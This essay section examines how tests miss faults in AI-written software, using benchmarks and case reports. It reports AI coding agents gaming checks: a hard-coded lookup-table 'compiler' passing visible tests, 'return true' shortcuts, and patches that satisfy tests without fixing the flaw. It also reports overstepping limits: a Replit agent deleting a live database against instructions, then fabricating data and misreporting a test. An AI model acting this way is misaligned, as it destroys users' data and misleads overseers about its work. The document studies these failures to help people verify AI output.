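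Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured failures of this kind on 30 programming tasks. The smallest was a program that reads a common data format, which took about 1,500 lines in the reference version, and the largest was the core of an operating system, at about 110,000 lines. Agents received a written specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, each of which checked one feature. The held-out tests, 93 on average, combined features that the specification already described. The reference version passed both sets. The researchers then calculated a gap for each program:

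gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

One task was to build a database that answers questions about tables. The visible tests checked separately whether it could join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A typical held-out test joined tables of employees and departments, grouped the result by department and filtered the groups. One agent had written separate code for each feature, and the grouping code could not find columns that came from the join. Its program passed all of the visible tests and 35 percent of the held-out ones.

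Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests on every task, but the gap between visible and held-out pass rates varied widely. For tasks whose reference version had fewer than 10,000 lines, the worst gap was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100, meaning a program passed every visible test and no held-out test. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of the runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the reference version's size. Size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

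Models that scored higher on a general knowledge exam had smaller gaps, but even the best had some. Working longer did not reliably help, and some of the most severe gaps grew as agents kept revising. The strongest models in the study were GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, so current models presumably do better. Payroll for one ward is also a small program compared with those in the study. But a nurse manager would face a difficulty that *SpecBench* deliberately excluded by specifying how features should combine, because her two scenarios leave open whether the 4 hours should earn 204 dollars or 216.

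### Bugs and gaming look the same in a pass report

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call every positive gap reward hacking, which is too broad. Suppose every feature of a program works in 95 percent of the situations a test might put it in, and the failures are independent. A test of one feature would pass 95 percent of the time and a test that needs three features to work would pass 86 percent, so ordinary bugs alone would produce a gap of 9 points.

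Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues did find one flagrant case. An agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions for the machine. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The resulting "compiler", which only looked up answers in the table, passed 97 percent of the visible tests and failed every held-out one. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. The software managing the run kept the lookup table because it passed more of the visible tests.

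Such exploits were rare. Most of the large gaps came from features that did not work together, as in the database, and the researchers acknowledge that the database agent was not deliberately cheating. Whether the cause is an exploit or features that do not work together, a nurse manager who sees only the pass report would not know that the nurses' pay is wrong.

Telling an agent not to special-case tests can discourage gaming, but it won't help when the agent has written the overtime code in good faith and not thought about night shifts. If she asks that agent whether it took any shortcuts, it can truthfully say no. She would learn more by asking what the pay would be for a week with both overtime and night shifts.

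Held-out tests revealed much more in *SpecBench* than in *EvilGenie*, where they barely improved the detection of gaming. *EvilGenie* took its held-out tests from the same set as the visible ones, so a program that passed the visible tests would usually pass the others too. Its puzzles were also small, with few features to combine. *SpecBench* used a different kind of held-out test on much larger programs, and it looked for any failure to meet the specification instead of trying to distinguish cheating from honest mistakes.

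If a nurse manager holds back ten scenarios, some of them should therefore combine her rules instead of repeating the kinds of weeks the agent has already seen. Combined scenarios find more faults, but the 3/n bound does not apply to them because they are hand-picked. A gap of 35 points also does not mean that 35 percent of payslips would be wrong.

### Showing the agent the missing tests

To narrow the gap, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues added combined tests to the visible ones and left the held-out tests unchanged. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task and hardly changed on several others. On the compiler task it rose by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy more tests whose requirements conflicted in closely connected code.

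The improvement on the database task is less certain than it looks, because the task had only 11 held-out tests, each worth 9 points. Still, an agent that can combine two rules would plausibly do so once a test required it. If the combination is hard to program, the agent may respond to another visible test by just adding a patch.

A second compiler shows a different kind of omission. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 186,000 lines of code under continuous human supervision and checked its work against a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs, all of which the compiler passed. On *SpecBench*'s compiler task, the compiler passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the held-out ones, although about half of the held-out tests came from that same suite.

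Nearly all of the difference came from programs that a compiler should reject. For example, the compiler accepted a program that passed three numbers to a function that takes two. The suite of 900 had checked the results of correct programs but not whether incorrect programs produced an error. The compiler passed more than 97 percent of the combined tests on valid programs, so the difference reflects what its builders had tested for rather than a difficulty combining features.

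People who write scenarios can easily make the same omission, because they usually describe work as it ought to go. A nurse manager's twenty scenarios might all contain valid shifts. If someone then enters 26 hours for a single day, or two shifts that overlap, the program may calculate the pay without reporting an error.

### Faults behind the scores on standard benchmarks

*SpecBench*'s researchers wrote both sets of tests themselves. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead audited solutions that had already passed the official tests of five coding benchmarks. For each solution, an AI auditor read the task, looked for requirements that the solution might violate and wrote tests for them. The system, TestJack, kept a test only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it and a second AI agreed that the task required the behaviour. A solution that failed such a test counted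 as faulty.

| Benchmark | Solutions that passed the official tests | Faulty, according to TestJack |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |
| All | 4,487 | 34.4% |

The solutions came from models such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSWE supplied most of the solutions, and without it the overall figure would be 18.6 percent. DeepSWE's high rate is notable because its tests were written from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of older benchmarks.

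These percentages are not failure rates in ordinary use, because the auditor searched for any violation it could find, and some were minor. For example, one faulty solution sent a protected cookie, a small file that identifies a user to a website, over an encrypted connection of a different type from the one the task named. An AI also made the final decision on what each task required.

Other faults would matter to any user. One task was to make a music server store the locations of album pictures. The official test checked only that the program detected a picture file. GPT-5.6 Sol's solution detected the file but never created the place in the database where the locations were supposed to go. Claude Opus 4.7's program for another task could import cookies and keep those marked "secure" off unencrypted connections. But when it imported a secure cookie, it lost the mark and sent the cookie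 over unencrypted connections. The official tests checked importing and security separately, and the program passed both.

A third task concerned readers' notes about books. When a library merged two records, the program had to keep any notes that conflicted, count the conflicts and move the rest. The official test contained one conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol's program reported one conflict however many there were, and moved none of the other notes. Yao and colleagues do not claim that the model meant to cheat, partly because the task's wording included the phrase "one failure". A librarian could have written a second test with two conflicts, which would have caught the fault.

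### Tests written before anyone sees the program

TestJack also has a cheaper version, which first writes tests from the task, the existing tests and the reference solution, without looking at any agent's work. On three of the benchmarks, those tests caught 13.4 percent of the solutions that the full audit had found faulty. The system then examined up to three solutions per task, turned the faults it found into tests and ran these on the other solutions. That raised the share caught to 72.4 percent.

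About half of the solutions that the cheaper version rejected had passed the full audit, so many of its rejections are disputed. But the increase suggests that many faults are hard to foresee from a description of the task. Someone planning tests in advance would probably not have thought of the fault in one solution, which treated a dot at the end of a web address as if it were at the beginning and so accepted cookies it should have refused.

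A nurse manager who writes all her scenarios before the agent starts is in a similar position, except that she has no reference solution to check them against. She could improve her chances by writing a few more once she has a program to try. Software that compares alternative programs and shows her the weeks on which they differ would help for the same reason, because it also works from finished programs.

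Some disagreements came from gaps in the task description, which Yao and colleagues found in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks. One task was to monitor a website and announce its recovery after a set number of successful checks in a row. The description did not say whether, with the number set to two, the announcement should report a count of 2 or a count already reset to 0. The reference solution reported 0 and all seven agents' solutions reported 2. TestJack did not count this against the agents. A scenario settles this kind of question well, and the researchers suggest adding one sentence to the task and one acceptance example.

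Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that benchmarks often take their tests from a specific change to a project, and that these tests may reject other valid solutions. For an expert, this is less dangerous than a test that is too lenient, because it shows up as a failed step.

### Working software that is not secure

Researchers have measured the gap most often for security. Vero and colleagues (2025), in *BaxBench*, had models write the server side of web applications, the part that stores data and decides who may use it. The 392 tasks covered 28 kinds of application in 14 software frameworks. The researchers tested whether each program worked and then attacked it. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, wrote correct programs for 62 percent of tasks. Attacks succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs, though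 these models are now long out of date.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports more recent results on SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks built from the history of open-source projects. Each task is based on a feature that a programmer had written with a security flaw, which somebody later repaired. The researchers removed the feature, asked an agent to write it again, and ran the project's functional tests as well as tests for the flaw.

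Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* extends SusVibes to 200 tasks and has tracked newer models during 2026. The table's first row comes from the original study and the rest from Endor Labs. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports the results for the two newest Claude models, and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports the result for GPT-6 Astra.

| Agent and model | Solutions that worked | Worked and were secure | Working solutions that were insecure |
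|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 87% |
| Cursor with GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced working solutions equally often in Cursor, but GPT-5.5's solutions were secure about twice as often. The functional tests could not have revealed this difference. The newest models, from September 2026, are clearly better than those of 2025, but more than half of their working solutions still contained a security flaw.

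The figures overstate the danger in ordinary software because of how the researchers chose the tasks. A feature qualified only if the original programmer's version had passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, so the original programmers would have scored 0 percent on security. The results show how agents perform on features where people have already made security mistakes, which is a hard and somewhat unfair test. Endor Labs also sells security tools for coding agents. It excluded solutions that a model had apparently remembered from its training, but including them would change Fable 5.1's share of insecure solutions by only about one percentage point.

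*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a similar result from two established benchmarks. Four models solved 83 to 95 percent of 200 tasks, but only 24 to 36 percent of their answers both worked and avoided the security flaw being tested. Checkmarx, a security company, paid for the study and said it had not influenced the conclusions.

AI agents still produce software that works but is insecure, even when asked for secure software. The agents in Endor Labs' tests had instructions to follow good security practice. In the original study, Zhao, Wang and colleagues told the agent specifically which type of flaw to avoid, but the share of solutions that worked and were secure rose only from 11.8 to 15.1 percent. A nurse manager would be unlikely to know which type of flaw to name.

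Flaws can also spread as a program grows. Vechev (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, found that agents wrote vulnerable code more often when the surrounding code was vulnerable. The effect was small for new web applications, where insecure surrounding code lowered the share of correct and secure programs by an average of 3.4 percent. It was 35.4 percent in C and C++ projects, where the agents had to manage the computer's memory safely. The agents had used the flawed code as a model, yet when asked to explain their choices, they recognised the flaw they had introduced in about 70 percent of cases.

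Repairs need the same scrutiny. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious vulnerabilities in existing software. The models often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a vulnerability, or added code that satisfied the tests without fixing the underlying cause. Six cases are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but an expert who reports a leak and then sees a passing test should not assume the leak is fixed.

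Someone has to read the code of every solution to find out which ones are secure. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, estimates that this review costs roughly 7,800 dollars for Fable 5.1's run. A domain expert who does not program cannot do it alone.

### Changes that maintainers would turn down

Software can also pass its tests and do its job but still be unfit for others to build on. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their projects without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. Most of these changes had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that draws its tasks from real repairs.

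Maintainers judge inconsistently, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68 percent. METR divided each model's approval rate by that figure, so a model with 34 percent of its changes approved would score 50. Even after this adjustment, scores averaged 24 points lower than those from the automated tests. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the projects.

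Maintainers rejected some changes for being wordy or ignoring the project's conventions, some for breaking other parts of the software, and some for not solving the problem at all. A domain expert might reasonably care less about style than a maintainer does, but the other two faults would affect her directly. Both occurred in small tasks, for which the human repairs in the sample changed about 17 lines on average.

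METR does not conclude that agents are incapable of better work. Better instructions might have removed many of the problems, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Each agent also had a single attempt, with no chance to respond to a reviewer. But the same is true when an expert accepts a program as soon as its scenarios pass, because she has no reviewer to send comments back.

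Poor code may cause her problems later even if she never looks at it. When the overtime rule changes, an agent has to find every place in the program that uses it. If earlier agents copied the calculation into five places, the next one may change only four. She would see the error only if a scenario tested the fifth.

### Which gaps a domain expert could close

Some of these faults have technical causes but plain symptoms. A missing database column means nothing to a nurse manager, but she can state that a payslip must still be there after someone closes and reopens the program. The cause doesn't matter as long as a person who only uses the software could describe the wrong result.

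| What went wrong | A version for payroll | Could she write the scenario? |
|---|---|---|
| Two features worked separately but not together | Overtime hours at night | Yes |
| The program handled one conflict but not several | Three nurses claim the same shift | Yes |
| The program accepted invalid input | Someone enters a 26-hour shift | Yes |
| The program did not store its results | Payslips vanish after a restart | Yes |
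| People who had not logged in could read a log of errors | Anyone on the network can read the payroll log | Only if she knows that the log exists |
| The time a refusal took revealed who had an account | A stranger works out which nurses have accounts | Very unlikely |
| Harmful commands got through in unusual characters | A note on a timesheet runs a program on her computer | Very unlikely |
| The code was hard to change | The next agent misses a copy of the overtime rule | Not for the code itself, only for its later effects |

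Compagna describes how the original version of Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, let anyone on the network read its error log without a password. A scenario for this is easy to write: "Given someone who has not logged in, When they open the error log, Then they see nothing." But a nurse manager would think of payslips, which she uses, before a file that the agent created for its own purposes. She could ask the agent to list every page and file that the program makes available, and she could then say who may open each one. The list might be incomplete, but she would not have to guess which files exist.

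The account example is one of Zhao, Wang and colleagues' cases. Checking a password normally takes a program a noticeable amount of time. For accounts without a usable password, the agent's version skipped the check and refused the login immediately, so an attacker could measure the delay and discover which account names were real. Every refusal was correct, and every scenario about refusals would have passed. A scenario could require all refusals to take equally long, but someone would need to know about the attack to write it.

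The unusual characters come from a program that removes dangerous commands from text before a web page displays it. Compagna explains that the original version checked the text before converting full-width letters, which are common in East Asian typing, into ordinary ones. An attacker could write a command in full-width letters, and it would pass the check and then become a working command. Fable 5.1 was the only model Endor Labs had tested that converted the letters before checking the text.

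A security specialist could write the tests for such attacks once, so that the domain expert doesn't have to, because the attacks are much the same for a payroll program as for a booking system. A company that sells coding agents could then run the tests on everything its agents build. *BaxBench*'s automated attacks already work roughly like this. The company would have to hide some of the tests from the agents and replace them regularly, for the same reason that a nurse manager needs new weeks to test with after a repair. The tests would cover only the attacks that somebody had thought to include.

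Checking combinations of pay rules is a better use of her own time, because no specialist outside the hospital knows how those rules should combine. A simple program could list her ten rules, show which of the 45 pairs no scenario covers, and prompt her about the uncovered pairs that can occur in the same week.

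## Reports from projects in which nobody reads the code

Some professional programmers have stopped reading the code their agents write and rely on tests instead, much as domain experts would under the proposal. *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (2026) reports that over four months, the vast majority of changes to one team project, Terminal.Gui, were merged without anyone reading them. Unlike the domain experts, these engineers could read the code if they wanted to. Their reports show how much a real project can rely on tests, and how much technical work goes into those tests.

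### StrongDM's hidden scenarios

StrongDM sells software that controls who may use which of a company's systems. In July 2025 its co-founder Justin McCarthy and two colleagues started a team in which people were not allowed to write or review code. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) recalls that the team did not get far until it added tests, and that the AI agents then began to take shortcuts. One was the line `return true`, which makes a function give the result "yes" whatever its input. A function that checks whether a user may open a file would then approve every user, and would pass any test in which the user should be approved.

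Tests stored with the code had another weakness, because an agent could rewrite them to match the program. The team therefore wrote scenarios that follow a user from beginning to end, and often kept them outside the codebase, as held-out tests. An AI judges the results, and the team calculates what it calls satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all runs observed

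McCarthy uses a fraction because much of the team's software itself contains AI and can behave differently from one run to the next. A payroll program doesn't need such a judge, because each nurse's pay has one correct amount. An average could also mislead the nurse manager, since 98 percent satisfaction might mean either that the program occasionally gets any nurse's pay wrong or that it underpays the same 8 of 400 nurses every week.

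The team also built working copies of six outside services that its software depends on, including Slack, Google Docs and Okta, which manages logins. It could then run thousands of scenarios an hour and cause failures that would be dangerous in the real services. Simon Willison, a programmer who visited the team in October 2025, explains the method in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking at the code* (2026). An agent built each copy from the service's public documentation. The copy then had to work with the software that other companies use to connect to the real service. StrongDM's product could still pass every scenario and fail later because the real service did something that its copy did not.

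Willison finds the hidden scenarios fascinating and compares them to aggressive testing by an outside quality-assurance team, which is expensive but highly effective. He was surprised that anyone would build security software this way. His main reservation is the cost. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI, or about $20,000 a month, and Willison finds the method far less interesting at that price. Neither reports a satisfaction score or the number of faults that reached customers.

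Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the same class of technology writes the software and judges it, so both may miss the same faults. Suppose 10 percent of runs would fail a user and the judge detects only half of those. It would report 95 percent satisfaction instead of 90, and more runs would not correct the error. A person could find the problem without reading any code, because a random sample of 60 approved runs would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one bad one.

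The critique also covers responsibility. If an error that no human saw lets an intruder in, it is unclear whether the engineers, the AI provider or the company that sold the product is liable. Software contracts still carry the same disclaimers as when people wrote and reviewed every line. Stanford Law School suggests that a confident supplier could offer a warranty tied to its scenarios and satisfaction scores, but says that nobody has done so. A nurse manager who commissions her own payroll tool would have no supplier to offer her such a warranty.

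### Martin's assembly line

Robert Martin, who defended automated acceptance tests against Shore in 2013, now uses them to control agents, and he does not read the code the agents write. In Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026), he explains that he does not read the binary code a compiler produces either, and that he has learned to trust "a properly constrained AI" within limits.

The comparison between agents and compilers fits a programmer's experience better than a domain expert's. A compiler starts from a program that already specifies what should happen in all or nearly all cases, while an agent works from scenarios and a conversation that may leave even the overtime rule undecided.

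Martin publishes his set-up under the name unclebob. In the largest version of *SwarmForge*, six agents pass the work along like an assembly line:

1. The specifier turns the user's request into Gherkin scenarios and a procedure for trying the program through its screens.
2. The coder writes the program and its tests.
3. The cleaner simplifies the code and removes duplication.
4. The architect checks how the parts fit together and whether property-based tests cover the requirements.
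5. The hardener plants faults in both the program and the scenarios to see whether the tests notice.
6. The last agent follows the procedure from the first step, working through the screens as a user would.

Planting faults in the scenarios automates the trial of changing 1380 to 1381, so the nurse manager would not have to repeat it whenever an agent rewrote a step definition. But the tests can catch every planted fault even if the program uses the wrong overtime rule. Suppose the program calculates overtime by the day, but the hospital calculates it by the week. If the hardener changes the daily threshold from 8 hours to 9, the pay for the 44-hour week falls from 1,380 to 1,365 dollars and the scenario fails. The planted fault is caught, but the program still uses the daily rule. In *Uncle Bob's Agent Pipeline*, Bailador describes a version in which an agent also writes a new test for each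 planted fault that the existing tests miss. If the agent takes the expected result from the program, the new test protects the program's current behavior, including its mistakes.

Codeminer42's *Stop Reading AI Code. Start Measuring It. (A Rails Playbook.)* applies advice that Martin posted in April 2026 to a small web application. The application passed all five of its quality checks. Its tests ran 96.6 percent of the code but missed about 540 of 1,775 planted faults, or 30 percent. The check on planted faults still passed because it required only that the score not fall below the first run's.

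One of the post's examples is a test for subscribing to a topic. It checks that the user lands on the right page afterwards, but would still pass if somebody deleted the line of code that saves the subscription. A domain expert could improve the test by adding a step where the user comes back later and the subscription is still there. She would be less able to test for the other problems that Codeminer42 says the checks miss, such as security flaws, memory leaks and two people changing the same record at once.

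*Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026) quotes an August post in which Martin says "I barely look at the code" but also that the work takes all his engineering skill. Agents finish small tasks ten to twenty times as fast as he could, but with the checks he imposes, he works about five times as fast overall. If all his work consisted of such tasks, the checks and repairs would take between half and three quarters of the total time.

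He also has an agent audit each finished task, and warns people to read its answer carefully, especially the part about what it has not done. A domain expert could understand an entry such as "night shifts not implemented", but perhaps not one about how the program handles a lost connection. Noqta lists financial transactions among the cases where people should still read the code, and payroll would probably count.

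### Vaccari's tests as data

A November 2026 article by Matteo Vaccari of the consultancy Thoughtworks, which Fowler (2026) summarises in *Recent Changes*, comes close to the proposal. Vaccari argues that when an AI writes the code, developers become its customers, so customer tests become the main contract between people and the AI. He would keep those tests in data files, where people can more easily protect them from an agent's unexpected changes.

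*A Harness for Behaviour* (Vaccari, 2026), the slides for an earlier talk, shows how this works. An AI builds the program that runs the tests and drafts a table of inputs and expected results. The developer then checks the table and adds missing rows. If an agent changes an expected result, the change is visible in the table, whereas it could go unnoticed among hundreds of lines of test code. Vaccari acknowledges the resemblance to Fit. The main difference is that an AI can now write the connecting code with little effort, which makes it practical for a team to use a separate format for each subject.

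In Vaccari's example for the board game Memoir '44, the test format includes a small map made of letters. One unit can attack a second but not a third, because woods block the view. Anyone who knows the game could check that. A hospital could use a format in which each row looks like a line of the ward's roster. Another of Vaccari's examples, a test from a working system, is harder to read. It contains web addresses, user roles and the response code 403, so a domain expert would need help with it.

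Even a readable table can contradict the rule it illustrates. One slide gives the rule that, if an order brings stock below a safe level, the shop should back-order enough "to bring it to twice the safe level". With a safe level of 10, the stock should therefore return to 20. The last column below shows the back-orders that would achieve this:

| Stock after the order | Back-order in Vaccari's table | Back-order needed to reach 20 |
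|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 11 |
| 7 | 20 | 13 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| −3 | 20 | 23 |

The table follows a different rule, which is always to order twice the safe level. Either rule could suit a shop, and the slide may just be loosely worded. But an agent that had to pass the table would build the table's rule, and a shopkeeper who had approved the sentence would end up with too much stock. Moving the tests into data protects them from the agent's changes, but it doesn't correct a table that was already wrong when somebody approved it.

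### Projects with a ready supply of right answers

Some of the most impressive unread programs copy existing software. In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) describes a group that built a copy of the GNU compiler for the programming language COBOL, 70,000 lines of code, in three days. He adds that good regression tests, which check that software still does what it did before, are extremely valuable. The original program serves as the test oracle for a copy because it can supply the right answer for any input.

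Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for two weeks on a compiler for the language C, which came to 100,000 lines, at a cost of just under $20,000. The agents had no internet access and no active human help, but they had large test suites that compiler engineers had built up over the years.

| What Carlini tried | Result |
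|---|---|
| Most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests | 99% of tests passed |
| Compiling the Linux kernel for ARM and RISC-V processors | Worked |
| Compiling it for x86 processors | Worked, but the established compiler GCC had to do one part |
| Compiling well-known programs such as SQLite, Redis and Doom | Worked |
| Compiling other projects | Worked for many, but not all |
| Producing fast programs | Slower than GCC's with all of GCC's optimisations switched off |
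| Replacing GCC's assembler and linker, which finish the job | Still had bugs |

On x86 processors, Linux needs start-up code that fits in 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it used GCC for that part, which Carlini calls cheating. A test that only checked whether Linux started would have passed. Carlini knew what had happened and reported it, but somebody who saw only the pass report would have believed that the new compiler had compiled everything itself.

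Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the agents' environment. The tests had to be nearly perfect, or the agents would solve the wrong problem. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added a system that ran the tests on every change and enforced the results more strictly.

Compiling the Linux kernel required a different method, because all sixteen agents kept running into the same bug and overwriting each other's repairs. Carlini had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compile the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault lay in the new compiler's files, and the agents could narrow it down by giving some of those files back to GCC. If they halved the group each time, ten rounds would reduce 1,000 files to about one. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were combined, and finding those required another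 technique.

Carlini warns that it is easy "to see tests pass and assume the job is done". Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler project LLVM, soon reviewed the compiler's code and was generally impressed. A comparable expert is unlikely to volunteer to review a payroll tool for one ward.

Aaron Stannard's project is smaller and has had more everyday use. *Software 2.0* describes a parser, a program that works out the structure of a typed computer command. An AI assistant called Netclaw uses the parser to decide whether a command matches one that its user has already approved. If the parser makes a mistake, Netclaw may run a command the user never approved. Netclaw has thousands of active installations, and Stannard rarely reads the parser's code.

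Stannard gives three reasons why this works. The parser has a narrow task, and stops with a warning when a command is too complex to analyse. It is quick to check, because thousands of commands run through it in under a minute. And he runs Netclaw himself, so he soon sees mistakes and adds them to the tests.

*Software 2.0* calls this "verification, not testing", because it is meant to be exhaustive. But nobody can try every possible command, so Dijkstra's limit still applies. The tests are strong mainly because Stannard's team took thousands of the commands from actual use. New commands received after each version serve as held-out tests, and some have shown that an improvement broke something that used to work.

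A nurse manager who wants to replace an old payroll system is in a similar position. Last year's payslips show what staff were paid for real weeks, so she could turn 300 of them into held-out scenarios without working out any pay herself. If she chose them at random and all passed, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1 percent, provided that the old payslips were right and neither the pay rules nor the ward's shifts had changed. If the tool did something new, she would have no past results to test it against.

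Stannard does not recommend his method for most software. Applications for ordinary users hold personal data and passwords and connect to other systems, and he considers these features hard to verify affordably. A payroll program has most of them.

### The technical work behind the tests

All of these projects needed technical work that a domain expert could not do or direct without help. A company that sells coding agents could take over some of it:

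| Project | Technical work | Could a company supply it ready-made? |
|---|---|---|
| StrongDM | Keeping scenarios away from the agents, setting up an AI judge, and copying six services | Mostly, but not a copy of a hospital's own roster system |
| Martin's assembly line | Dividing the work among agents, choosing limits for complexity, and interpreting audits | Yes, except for interpreting the audits |
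| Vaccari's tables | Deciding which part of the program each table should test, and simulating outside services | Partly |
| Stannard's parser | Limiting the task, cleaning up thousands of real commands, and defining a correct result | Only the tools |
| Carlini's compiler | Finding test suites, noticing new kinds of mistake, and devising the comparison with GCC | Only for compilers |

Agents can write nearly all the code that this work involves, but knowing that the work is needed is harder. A nurse manager could ask an agent to run every scenario after each change, but she would first have to suspect that a new feature might break an old one. Suppliers could build in many such precautions. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, as saying that production code written by Claude must meet a higher standard than human code. Cherny says Anthropic's own precautions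 include automated code and security reviews and daily tests that try to crash the software with unusual inputs.

A domain expert could, however, follow Stannard's example and limit the task without technical help, because the limits depend on the purpose of the software. She could have the payroll tool refuse any week with a combination of rules that no scenario covers, and send it to a person. The tool would pay fewer nurses wrongly, though it would also process fewer weeks.

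### Three failures and the scenarios they needed

The author of *How to Test AI-Generated Code Without Losing Your Mind (or Your Users)* had an agent build a feature in eight minutes. All its tests passed, the code review looked clean, and it went live on a Friday. By Monday, three users had reported corrupted data. The program silently rounded numbers with too many decimal places, and the agent's tests contained only shorter ones. This scenario could have caught it:

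```
Scenario: A long decimal stays as it is
  Given a reading of 0.123456789
  When a user opens the dashboard
  Then the reading is 0.123456789
```

A chemist who works with very small concentrations might well think of this, but a nurse manager used to dollars and cents probably would not. According to the anecdote, the program handled 95 percent of inputs correctly, so 20 random inputs would all have passed about 36 percent of the time. A property-based check that every number comes out exactly as it went in would have been more reliable, and an expert could easily state that rule.

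Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, had a more serious fault. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he had not written a line of its code. The security company Wiz soon found that outsiders could read and change its database, which held about 1.5 million access keys, 35,000 email addresses and private messages. The scenario is short:

```
Scenario: A stranger asks for private messages
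  Given someone who has not logged in
  When they request all private messages
  Then they receive none
```

A domain expert could easily have thought of that sentence, but the scenario might still have passed. The obvious step definition would open the website without logging in and look for messages. Wiz instead queried the database directly, using a key that the website sent to every visitor. The step definition would have had to do the same to catch the fault. An expert who cannot read step definitions would not know which of these checks the test made.

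The third failure happened while an agent was still building the software. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was making an application with Replit's coding agent and had told it to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives, and then said that nobody could restore it. Lemkin restored the data himself. By his account, the agent had also made up data and misreported a test.

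No scenario about the application could have prevented this, because acceptance tests check what the software does and not what the agent does while building it. The safeguard is to give the agent no access to live data, and Replit afterwards announced that it would separate development databases from live ones automatically. An acceptance test could still have limited the damage:

```
Scenario: Recover from a lost database
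  Given last night's backup and an empty database
  When the manager restores the backup
  Then all 400 nurses' records are back
```

A nurse manager might think of testing the backups, since anybody who has lost a file knows why they matter. But this test is dangerous if somebody has connected it to the live payroll database. The test needs an empty database, and its first step definition may create one by deleting everything it finds, including the payroll records.

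Reading the code does not always prevent failures either. Goldsmith describes a June 2026 flaw in a public project of the data company Snowflake. Anyone could hide a command in the title of a problem report, and an automated system would run it. Five days after the relevant code change went in, an AI agent from Wiz used the flaw to get read access to Snowflake's internal engineering records. A GitHub AI tool had co-authored the change, though Wiz could not tell whether the tool had introduced the flaw or overlooked it. According to Goldsmith, a person had approved the change. An acceptance test for this flaw would need a title containing a command, and a domain expert would be very unlikely to think of that or to know that an automated system read the titles.

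### Missing failure rates

These cases cannot show how often unread software fails, because nobody knows how many projects there are. Suppose people build 1,000 applications without reading the code, and 200 of them (20 percent) fail badly. If builders write about 5 percent of the successes and 1 percent of the failures, readers will see 40 successes and 2 failures, which suggests a failure rate of about 5 percent. If journalists instead cover 20 percent of the failures and 1 percent of the successes, readers will see 40 failures and 8 successes, which suggests a rate of about 83 percent.

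Some of these reports also come from people with a professional interest in the results. Carlini works for the company whose model wrote the compiler, Vaccari teaches courses on the methods in his slides, and Goldsmith's company sets up agents for clients. That doesn't make their accounts false. Carlini lists the compiler's faults in detail, and Stannard says that his own method does not suit most projects. But failed projects are probably less likely to be reported. A hospital that stopped using a roster tool after a month, for example, would have little reason to publish anything about it.

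Some failures also take longer to appear than the periods these reports cover. McCarthy's account came out less than seven months after the team started. A payroll program could run for that long without applying the rule for carrying unused leave into a new year.

Outsiders can measure how common a fault is when it is visible from outside the software. In 2025, staff at Replit scanned 1,645 applications that people had made with a competing tool, Lovable, and found that 170, or about 10 percent, exposed users' data. A scan cannot find wrong overtime pay, because only somebody who knows the ward's rules and has the payslips can recognise it. A company that sells coding agents could measure how common such errors are by picking 200 new payroll tools at random on the day their users start building them, then having an accountant check a sample of payslips from each a year later. The count would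 include tools that had been abandoned.
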